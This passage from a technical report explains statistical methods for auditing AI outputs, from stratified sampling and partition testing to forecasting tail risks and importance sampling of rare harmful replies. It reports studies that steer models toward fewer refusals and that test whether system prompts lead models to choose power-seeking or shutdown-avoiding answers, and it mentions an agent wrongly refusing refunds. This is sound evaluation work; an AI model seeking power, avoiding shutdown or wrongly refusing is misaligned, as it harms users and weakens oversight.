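The remedy is to audit the winners. The auditor repeatedly draws a pool, lets the surrogate choose a candidate, and tests only that candidate. By the rule of three, about 300 clean tests show that at most 1% of winners are overrated. An auditor who tested random candidates and allowed for the worst case with pools of 100 would have to show that *p* is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean tests. This saving applies only to the claim that winners are rarely overrated. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying that the chosen candidate is also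 close to the best in its pool takes a number of tests that grows with the size of the pool, whatever the audit design.

The experiments use tables of numerical settings and network designs, not conversations, so the failure rates don't apply to chatbots. But the mathematics holds for any system that generates many answers and delivers the highest-scoring one. If a service writes 100 drafts for each request and logs all of them, an auditor who samples from the drafts will mostly read text that no user saw, so the sampling frame should contain only the delivered answers.

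## Stratified audits: theory and experiments

An auditor who suspects that payroll conversions are failing can sample them separately. In the running example, a sample of 14 payroll conversions is as likely to include a failure as a random sample of about 15,000 outputs from the whole log.

A *stratum* is a group of outputs that the auditor defines before sampling. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each stratum and weights each stratum's results by its size.

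### Weighting the strata

Suppose the auditor draws 300 payroll conversions and 2,700 other outputs, and reviewers find 60 failures, all of them in payroll. Dividing 60 by 3,000 gives a failure rate of 2%, a hundred times the true rate, because payroll files make up 10% of the sample but only 0.1% of the log. The correct estimate weights the failure rate found in each stratum, *p̂*ₕ, by that stratum's share of the log, *W*ₕ:

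$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here that gives 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0%, or 0.02%. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}$$

where *n*ₕ is the number of outputs sampled from stratum *h*, *N*ₕ is the number it contains, and *S*ₕ² is the variance within it, which is practically *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) for a defect that is either present or absent. Differences between strata do not appear in the formula because the auditor fixes in advance how many outputs come from each one.

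Under *proportional allocation*, each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the log. Compared with a simple random sample of the same size, this lowers the variance by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2$$

Stratifying helps only if failure rates differ between strata. If the rates are all equal, it does no harm. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard result that, for large strata, proportional allocation is at least as precise as simple random sampling, and the best possible allocation is at least as precise as proportional.

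### How many reviews each stratum needs

One more review in stratum *h* lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². Under the best allocation, an extra review must be equally useful in every stratum, because otherwise the auditor could lower the variance by moving one. The ratio *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/*n*ₕ is therefore the same everywhere, which gives *Neyman allocation*:

$$n_h=n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_j W_jS_j}$$

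Suppose the other outputs also fail, at a rate of 0.01%, so that the overall failure rate is 0.03%. The table compares three ways of allocating 3,000 reviews.

| Design | Payroll reviews | Standard error (percentage points) | Random outputs needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 3 | 0.032 | 3,000 |
| Proportional | 3 | 0.029 | 3,460 |
| Neyman | 115 | 0.019 | 8,330 |

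Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the auditor doesn't know but might estimate from a small pilot sample. If the pilot includes five payroll files, there is a 33% chance that all five are correct. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula allocates no further reviews to payroll. The auditor would report a payroll failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero, although five correct files are compatible with any failure rate up to 45%.

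As a precaution, auditors usually set a minimum sample for every stratum, even those that seem to have few failures. The minimum should depend on the lowest failure rate the auditor needs to detect. Fourteen reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when 20% of outputs fail, and 59 give the same chance when 5% fail.

Using the pilot's results to decide when to stop also causes bias. Suppose the auditor reviews five payroll files, reviews 95 more only if those five include a failure, and then averages all the results. If the true failure rate is 20%, the estimate averages 13.8% over many audits. It is too low because further reviews dilute a pilot with too many failures, while a pilot with none ends the audit with an estimate of 0%.

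In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) saw both problems in 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each of 1,000 answers per system. The researchers hid these judgments, revealed 250 per system under various designs, and compared the resulting estimates with the known averages.

An automated judge rated the answers in one system's top-scoring stratum as almost certainly supported by the evidence, so a Neyman-style rule cut that stratum's reviews from 25 to 5. People found support for only 77% of those answers, and the rule increased the mean squared error by 72% compared with proportional allocation. For another system, the five lowest-scoring strata did have no variation, and the same rule halved the error. When the researchers set the allocation from a pilot and averaged all the labels,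 the bias reached 1.8 percentage points. For the worst-affected system, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time.

### What a clean stratified sample guarantees

The zero-failure bound carries over to stratified samples under proportional allocation. If stratum *h* fails at rate *p*ₕ and contributes *n*ₕ = *nW*ₕ outputs, the chance that the whole sample is clean is

$$\prod_h(1-p_h)^{nW_h}=e^{\,n\sum_h W_h\ln(1-p_h)}\;\le\; e^{\,n\ln\left(1-\sum_h W_hp_h\right)}=(1-p)^n$$

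The inequality is Jensen's. The logarithm is a concave function, so a weighted average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the weighted average. A clean proportional sample is therefore never more likely than a clean simple random sample of the same size, and 3,000 clean outputs still show that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%. (The proof assumes that the strata are large compared with the samples and that each *nW*ₕ is a whole number.)

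This guarantees that stratifying does no harm, but the gain can be tiny. In the original payroll example, proportional allocation means reviewing three payroll files and 2,997 other outputs, which lowers the chance of a clean audit only from 55% to 51%.

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews this result for software testing and a proof of its converse, that no other allocation is always at least as good as random testing. Any other allocation samples some stratum at less than its share, and all the failures might be in that stratum. When the shares don't come to whole numbers, Chen, Tse and Yu suggest starting with one test per stratum and giving each further test to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate.

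An auditor can depart from proportional allocation and still bound the overall failure rate. If the sample contains no failures, the compatible failure rates are roughly those for which the sum of *n*ₕ*p*ₕ is at most 3. The overall rate is highest when every failure is in the stratum with the lowest sampling rate, so the overall limit is about three times the largest *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ. With 300 payroll files and 2,700 other outputs, this limit is 3 × 0.999/2,700, or 0.11%, compared with 0.10% under proportional allocation. The limit for payroll falls from 63% to 1%.

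Bounding each stratum's failure rate separately works for a handful of strata but takes a lot of reviewing when there are many. A 1% bound for the whole log takes about 300 clean reviews, so a separate 1% bound for each of 50 strata takes about 15,000. Each of those bounds also has its own 5% chance of error. If all 50 strata failed 1% of the time, the reviews would find no failures in two or three of them on average. For 95% confidence in all 50 bounds together, the auditor would need 688 clean reviews per stratum, or 34,400 in total. With the 5,000 rare task types from the earlier example, even 14 reviews of each type would mean 70,000 reviews in total.

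In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) use the phrase "divide and founder" to describe how, when a program is divided into parts, each part needs stronger assurance than the whole did. With 20 parts, keeping the chance of a hidden failure anywhere in the program to at most 0.1% means keeping the chance in each part to about 0.005%.

### The dispute over partition testing

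Software engineers have argued about strata since the 1970s. In *partition testing*, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes, for instance by the feature they use, and tries some inputs from each class, whereas random testing ignores the classes. Chen and colleagues recount that a 1978 textbook recommended random testing for the final testing of a program, while a 1979 textbook described it as probably the poorest method of all.

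In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation. They used 25 or 50 classes of input, and partition testing ran one test from each. Each class had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on almost every input. In the other classes, it failed on less than 5% of inputs. Partition testing was only slightly better at finding a failure. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partitioned ones.

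Hamlet and Taylor found this hard to believe and varied the settings of Duran and Ntafos's model, but random testing always remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

A simple case shows why the gap was so small. Suppose a program has *K* equally common classes, one of which always fails. One test per class always finds the failure. *K* random tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*K*, which is about 37% when *K* is large, so they are still about 63% as effective. Both methods run an average of one test in the failing class, so partitioning only removes the risk of missing that class by chance. This is the same gain as in the Jensen proof.

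Larger gains require extra tests where failures are likely. When Hamlet and Taylor made the failing classes rarer in ordinary use, running one test per class oversampled them, and random testing became as little as 77% as effective as partition testing. They also tried 24 classes that ordinary inputs rarely reached, with a low overall failure rate. If each of these classes had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, partition testing was clearly better. If the chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because the partitioned tests mostly went to rare classes that worked.

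In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used a mathematical model to show that partition testing does well when it groups failing inputs together and can do much worse than random testing when it undersamples the classes with failures. They also proved that it is never worse than random testing if all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994) extended this result to classes of any size, provided that each class receives tests in proportion to its size. In a later experiment on programs with deliberately inserted errors, testers divided the inputs into equal classes and drew one test from each. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by at most 27%.

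Gutjahr (1999) later found that partition testing compares more favorably with random testing when failure rates are uncertain before testing, and that treating those rates as known systematically favors random testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) rejects some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing.

Dividing a log into categories does little by itself to help an auditor of AI outputs. Oversampling payroll works because payroll files fail more often than other outputs. If the auditor had instead taken 1,500 reviews from payroll and 1,500 from everything else, and all the failures had been outside payroll, the audit would have had only about half its usual chance of catching a rare failure.

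Hamlet and Taylor also warned that tests designed to provoke failures don't represent ordinary use, so passing them is weak evidence of day-to-day reliability. A stratified audit partly avoids this problem because the auditor can oversample suspicious outputs and still get an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. To do so, the auditor must sample randomly within each stratum and weight each stratum's failure rate by its known share of the log.

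### Finding useful strata

The easiest strata to use are those already recorded in the log, such as the product, customer, model version or server. The misrouting bug at Anthropic would have added only about one poor answer to a random sample of 3,000 requests, even if misrouted requests produced poor answers 10% of the time instead of 5%. But if auditors had sampled 1,500 misrouted requests and 1,500 others, at those rates they would have found about 150 poor answers among the misrouted requests and 75 among the others, a difference that chance would typically change by only about 14. They could have found this difference by comparing requests by length and server type, without suspecting a routing error.

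Often the log doesn't record the property that matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging in 2020 and called it *hidden stratification*. A model that detects collapsed lungs may do well on X-rays that show a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and badly on those of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If the X-rays are labelled only "collapsed lung", the difference doesn't show in the average accuracy.

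Researchers have since developed *slice discovery* methods, which search test results for groups with unusually high error rates. A search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. If 100 task types all fail 5% of the time and an auditor reviews 20 outputs from each, there is an 80% chance that at least one type will show four or more failures, an apparent rate of 20% or higher. If the auditor picked out that type and reported its failure rate from the same 20 outputs, the reported rate would be at least four times the true rate.

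*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, June 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure that checks such patterns before an auditor reports them. The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and uses about half of the examples to compare the error rates with and without each property. The auditor then randomly shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples to create *decoys*, which have no real connection to the errors.

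The decoys show how large a difference can arise by chance. Suppose five of ten real properties and four of 200 decoys exceed some threshold. Since 2% of the decoys pass, about 0.2 of the ten real properties should pass by chance, which is 4% of the five that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimated share at or below 10%. It then requires each surviving pattern to appear in the remaining examples, in the same direction and with a difference of at least 10 percentage points.

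The researchers tested JANUS on 160 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered by looking up codes in linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for multiple tests, selected the same six patterns and raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials based on one benchmark, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using more decoys reduced these false alarms. So far, the decoys offer no clear advantage over established tests, but the checks on separate data are worth keeping because they reduced false alarms for both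 methods.

Neither public benchmark result rules out real patterns. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, JANUS detected a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It reached a detection rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points, even though half the examples had the property. The payroll problem would be far harder, because a random sample of 160 outputs has only a 15% chance of containing any payroll file.

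The auditor therefore depends on knowledge from outside the sample, such as complaints, incident reports and the structure of the product, and cannot assign extra reviews to a stratum that nobody has thought of.

### Automated scores as strata and as corrections

An AI grader can score every output in a log, but people can check only some. The auditor can use the grader's scores to decide which outputs people should check, to correct the estimate afterwards, or both.

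Prediction-powered inference, mentioned earlier, uses them as a correction. Let *f*ᵢ be the grader's score for output *i* and *y*ᵢ the human judgment. The basic estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the grader's average over all *N* outputs. The second estimates the grader's average error from the *n* outputs that people also checked. Suppose the grader marks 8% of the outputs in a log as wrong. In a random sample of 500, it marks 9% as wrong and people mark 5%. The correction is −4 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 4%.

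The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, because the correction removes the grader's bias on average. But a poor grader makes the estimate noisy. The usual remedy is to multiply the grader's scores in both terms by a weight λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the grader, and λ = 1 gives the formula above.

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined this correction with stratification. A grader may be reliable on simple factual questions but erratic on open-ended ones, so they split the data into ten strata by the grader's score and used a separate weight in each. They tested the method on machine-written summaries that people had rated for whether the source document supported them. With 300 human ratings, the confidence interval was about as narrow as with 600 ratings and no grader. Stratifying did not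 help in simulations where the grader was equally good in both strata.

In image classification, Fogliato and colleagues used a model's confidence to predict the chance that each answer was right, then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. The gain over simple random sampling ranged from none on some tasks to about tenfold on others, and was largest where the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones well. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because the predicted variances were wrong, so Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default.

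Fogliato and colleagues also found that correcting the estimate with the predictions added almost nothing once they had stratified the images. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues examined the same question for language models, changing either the estimate or the samples while keeping the other fixed. Besides the 19 question-answering systems, they used three datasets of human preferences between pairs of answers, with scores from two AI judges.

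Most of the gain came from stratifying. On the preference data, estimates from samples that ignored the scores had mean squared errors 7% to 62% higher than estimates from proportional samples of ten score strata. For one question-answering system, the error was almost three times as high. After stratifying, the best possible linear correction, calculated with all the human labels, reduced the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%.

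Correction and stratification largely use the same information. Without score strata, one correction method lowered the error on the preference data by 5.5% to 38%. With ten strata, the change in error ranged from a 0.8% reduction to a 0.5% increase. The outputs within a stratum already have similar scores, which leaves little to correct.

More elaborate designs had mixed results. One published method, which uses a pilot to choose individual outputs for human review, beat its own version with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple stratified average for only four. Neyman-style allocation improved the estimates for 13 systems but picked the best of the 19 slightly less often than proportional allocation (97.2% of trials versus 99.1%). Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a weighted average of the human labels.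 Too many strata can make estimates worse. With only 100 labels, ten score bins per task group gave worse estimates than five on one dataset, because most strata then had only two labels each.

The recommendation suits measures such as the share of supported answers, where both outcomes are common. Defects that affect one output in 5,000 need a different allocation and demand much more of the grader.

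### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a grader, like the hypothetical mental-health classifier described earlier, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. In the original payroll example, it would flag 1,800 of the day's 2,000 failures and about 10,000 good outputs.

The flagged share of 0.118% is almost six times the true failure rate of 0.02%. The grader is also poor at detecting a rise in failures, because if the true rate doubled, the flagged share would rise only to 0.136%.

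Prediction-powered inference removes the bias but may add more noise than it removes. In a random sample of 3,000, people and the grader would disagree about roughly three outputs, nearly all of them false alarms, and the correction depends entirely on those few. With λ = 1, the standard error is 0.058 percentage points, compared with 0.026 for human reviews alone. Even the ideal λ, about 0.15, would reduce the variance by only 14%, and the auditor could hardly estimate that λ from a sample that probably contains no failures.

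The same grader is much more useful for defining strata. The auditor could put the roughly 11,800 flagged outputs in one stratum and everything else in another, then have people review 300 of the flagged outputs and 2,700 of the rest. The standard error would fall to about 0.009 percentage points, a third of what a simple random sample of 3,000 would give. Reviewers would find about 46 real failures among the 300 flagged outputs, enough to learn which kinds of task are failing. In this example, most of these failures would be payroll files, so the auditor could use the grader to find a stratum they hadn't defined.

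However, this doesn't show how many failures the grader misses. The unflagged stratum contains 200 failures among almost 10 million outputs, and a sample of 2,700 would usually contain none of them. The weighted estimate would then be about 1,800 failures, give or take 240, which is close to the truth. But 2,700 clean outputs on their own are compatible with up to about 11,000 failures in the unflagged stratum. If the grader missed 5,000 failures of some other kind, the auditor would have about a one in four chance of sampling none of them. The calculated standard error would be just as small, because a stratum with no observed failures adds nothing to it.

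The auditor should therefore report the precise estimate of the number of failures among flagged outputs separately from the upper limit on the number among unflagged ones. Better grading narrows the estimate but doesn't change the upper limit, which depends on how many unflagged outputs people review.

### Sampling in proportion to value or risk

All the designs so far count each failure equally. For many purposes, some failures matter more than others, and the auditor can sample outputs with higher probability when their failure would be more serious.

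Suppose an AI agent approves 100,000 refunds in a month, 99,000 of $10 and 1,000 of $1,000. The large refunds account for about half of the $1.99 million total, but a simple random sample of 300 includes only about three of them. If all 300 sampled refunds are correct, the auditor can say that at most 1% of refunds were wrong. Almost all of the 1,000 large refunds could be wrong within that limit, so up to half the money may have gone out in error.

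Financial auditors avoid this problem with *monetary-unit sampling*. They draw dollars at random and check the invoice or payment each one belongs to. A $1,000 refund is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample as a $10 refund, and about half of the 300 draws fall on large refunds. If every refund checked is correct, the zero-failure bound limits the money wrongly paid to 1% of the total, about $20,000.

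The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability, shows how this works when some refunds are wrong. Let *x*ᵢ be the value of refund *i*, *X* the total value, and *y*ᵢ = 1 if the refund is wrong. Its inclusion probability is approximately *nx*ᵢ/*X*, so the estimated amount paid in error is

$$\hat L=\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{x_i\,y_i}{n x_i/X}=\frac{X}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}y_i$$

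The values cancel, so each wrong refund in the sample adds the same $6,633 to the estimate, whether it was for $10 or $1,000. The sample is less suitable for counting wrong refunds, because a wrong $10 refund then represents about 663 refunds and a wrong $1,000 refund about seven. The estimated count therefore depends heavily on how many small wrong refunds the sample happens to include.

Social-media companies similarly measure the prevalence of banned content by estimating its share of views instead of its share of posts, so a post that a million people see counts far more than one that ten people see. An AI developer could likewise weight a published answer by its number of readers, or an agent's turn by its length. If turns were sampled in proportion to their length, a 45-minute turn in the Claude Code data described earlier would be 60 times as likely to be chosen as a typical 45-second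 turn.

Auditors can also select outputs in proportion to a risk score, but a wrong score can make the estimate very unstable. If an ordinary-looking output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection and turns out to be a failure, it counts as 100,000 failures in the estimate. Setting a minimum selection probability limits this instability. Importance sampling, a technique for studying very rare failures, uses the same weighting. Dividing outputs into a few strata by value or risk is often simpler. According to Fogliato and colleagues, giving each output its own selection probability adds little to Neyman allocation when there are many strata.

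Value-weighted sampling cannot find wrongful refusals when the weights are dollars paid. If the agent wrongly refuses a $1,000 refund, the payment is $0, so the auditor will never draw that case. Finding these errors requires a separate sample of refusals, perhaps weighted by the amount each customer requested.

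## Estimating failures rarer than the sample can show

An auditor who can run the model, as well as count the failures in a log, can send the same prompt repeatedly and see how often the reply fails. The reply may vary because language models usually pick each token at random from several likely ones.

Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, *p*ᵢ, and the overall failure rate is the average of these over all prompts. Very different services can have the same average. One might fail 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. An audit that samples one reply per prompt would find about one failure per 1,000 replies in either service, so the auditor couldn't tell them apart.

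The auditor can measure *p*ᵢ by sampling many replies and counting the failures, although 100 clean replies are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 3%. The auditor can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact reply, even if it is one in a billion. But a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and this calculation covers only one.

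### What one reply per prompt hides

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models the same 90 risky prompts, first three times each and then 100 times each. He used the setting that makes replies least random. With three replies per prompt, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 replies per prompt, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts.

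Part of that drop occurs because more replies give each prompt more chances to fail. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the chance that all its replies are clean is 94% with three replies but only 13% with 100.

The definition of failure also had a large effect. When Broadwater counted only harmful replies, Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. Including other replies that failed to refuse raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 11. Counting gibberish replies as well raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 7.8% and cut the ratio to 2.5.

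To estimate the average failure rate, an auditor who can collect 9,000 replies should use 9,000 different prompts rather than repeat some, because replies to the same prompt tend to fail together, like outputs from the same session. Repeating prompts is useful for finding out which ones are dangerous, and how dangerous they are.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled far more replies, 10,000 for each of 313 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

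| Model | One most-likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to errors by the automated judge that graded the replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" reply even if the model never produced any. Olmo's result suggests the judge's false-alarm rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's replies. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, the rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000.

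### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

A service receives far more prompts than its developer can test, so the worst prompt it receives will probably be more dangerous than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much more dangerous it will be.

They first measure *p*ᵢ, which they call the *elicitation probability*, for every test prompt. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest probability is a rough estimate of *Q*(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of *Q*(100). A developer whose service receives 100,000 prompts needs *Q*(100,000), which is beyond the range of the test.

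To extrapolate, the researchers convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

This spreads out the very small probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁹ has a score of −3.0, 10⁻³ has −1.9, and 0.5 has 0.4. *Extreme value theory*, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, says that under fairly general conditions the largest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls in a straight line:

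$$\ln P(\psi_i>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The slope *a* is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/*n* and converting back to probabilities gives

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln *Q* by the same fraction. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%.

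The forecast is sensitive to the starting values. If the one-in-1,000 level were really 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as high, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

Developers can use the fitted tail to forecast the highest failure probability of any prompt, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, or the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one reply. That last chance is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the failure probability of prompt *i*, and it can be high even if every *p*ᵢ is low. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

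### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, because this takes much less compute than sampling replies. They also tested whether 100,000 different system prompts would lead a model to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

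The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict results for 10,000 or more, and some tests extrapolated over about three orders of magnitude. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, rather than a line to the ten highest. The table converts the forecasts' average logarithmic errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

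| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold for the harmful keyword (1,000 test prompts) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence (1,000 test prompts) | 20 | 320 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts leading to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

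The normal distribution did so badly because most prompts are harmless, and a curve that fits them well can be far off for the few dangerous ones.

The error factor of 50 for the harmful sentence seems inconsistent with the researchers' report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method usually gives a usable forecast but occasionally a very inaccurate one, and the developer can't tell in advance which it will be. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

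The most realistic test used full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would produce the harmful information more than half the time.

These results depend on the tail continuing in a straight line. In the payroll example, a test of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of containing no payroll file. The ten highest scores would then come from other tasks, and the line through them would not reflect the payroll task's 20% failure rate.

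*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training meant to make the tail of a model's risk scores easier to forecast. It notes that safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast may still understate the worst case.

The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. The researchers met this condition in their experiments by drawing both sets from one collection. They did not test what happens when users change their behavior, and they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

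### Importance sampling

A second approach makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The auditor draws replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weights each reply by how likely it was under the original model compared with the altered one. If *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are the probabilities of reply *x* under the original and altered models, and *y*ᵢ = 1 for a failure, the estimate from *n* altered replies is

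$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. An altered version gives the same harmful replies 20% of the time, because each is 2,000 times as likely as before. Among 1,000 altered replies, the auditor finds about 200 failures and gives each a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated failure rate for the original model is (200 × 1/2,000)/1,000, or 0.01%, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Getting the same precision from the original model would take about 2.5 million replies.

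Now suppose the model also has a second kind of harmful reply that the auditor doesn't know about. The original model produces such replies nine times in 10,000, which brings the true failure rate to 0.1%, but the alteration happens to cut them to one in a million. In 99.9% of audits, the 1,000 altered replies contain none of these failures, and the auditor again reports 0.01%, with a standard error of 6% of that estimate. The estimate is ten times too low, but the small standard error makes it look precise.

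In the remaining 0.1% of audits, one such reply appears with a weight of 900 and pushes the estimate to about 90%. The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance all the low estimates, but an auditor who runs it once will almost certainly get a low one. A plain sample of 3,000 replies from the original model would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

A common precaution is to draw part of the sample from the original distribution. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this *defensive mixture* for testing vehicles and drones in simulation. If half the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure can't throw the estimate far off. But 500 ordinary replies would still include no failures of the second kind 64% of the time. If none of the 500 fails, we can conclude only that the kinds of failure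 the altered model suppresses make up less than 0.6% of replies.

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, combines the weighted results with an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. It says the limit is valid only if the simulator is realistic enough, the assumed operating conditions are appropriate, and the calculation's statistical assumptions hold.

### Savings on harmful replies

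Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five models in the earlier table. To make harmful replies more likely, they added a *steering vector* to each model's internal activations, which made the model less likely to refuse. They then brought the altered model's replies closer to the original's, either by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or by having the original finish replies that the altered model had begun. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

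Estimates from 1,000 altered replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The researchers report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in two of the models, and it reduced the number of samples most where these were rarest.

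This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A sample of 10,000 is little use for checking probabilities much below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary replies contained no failures. One published estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹². An auditor would have to sample about 600 billion replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one such failure.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated risk. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but for a rewrite with nearly the same meaning it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors ones that are too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites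 did produce harmful replies quickly. To estimate the risk for a topic, an auditor therefore has to sample different wordings as well as different replies.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test. If they split the rewrites individually, as their description suggests, almost every request in the 70% had a near-copy in the 30%.

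The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models. Sampling from a given prompt also doesn't measure how often users send that prompt.

### Rare inputs instead of rare replies

An earlier line of work fixes the reply and varies the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often random inputs from a given distribution, such as strings of Python code, would make a model choose one particular token. The models they studied always chose the most likely next token, so only the input was random.

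Their models had only one, two or four layers, small enough that they could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimator 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling. One made individual input tokens more likely if they raised the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which can also find tokens that raise the score in combination.

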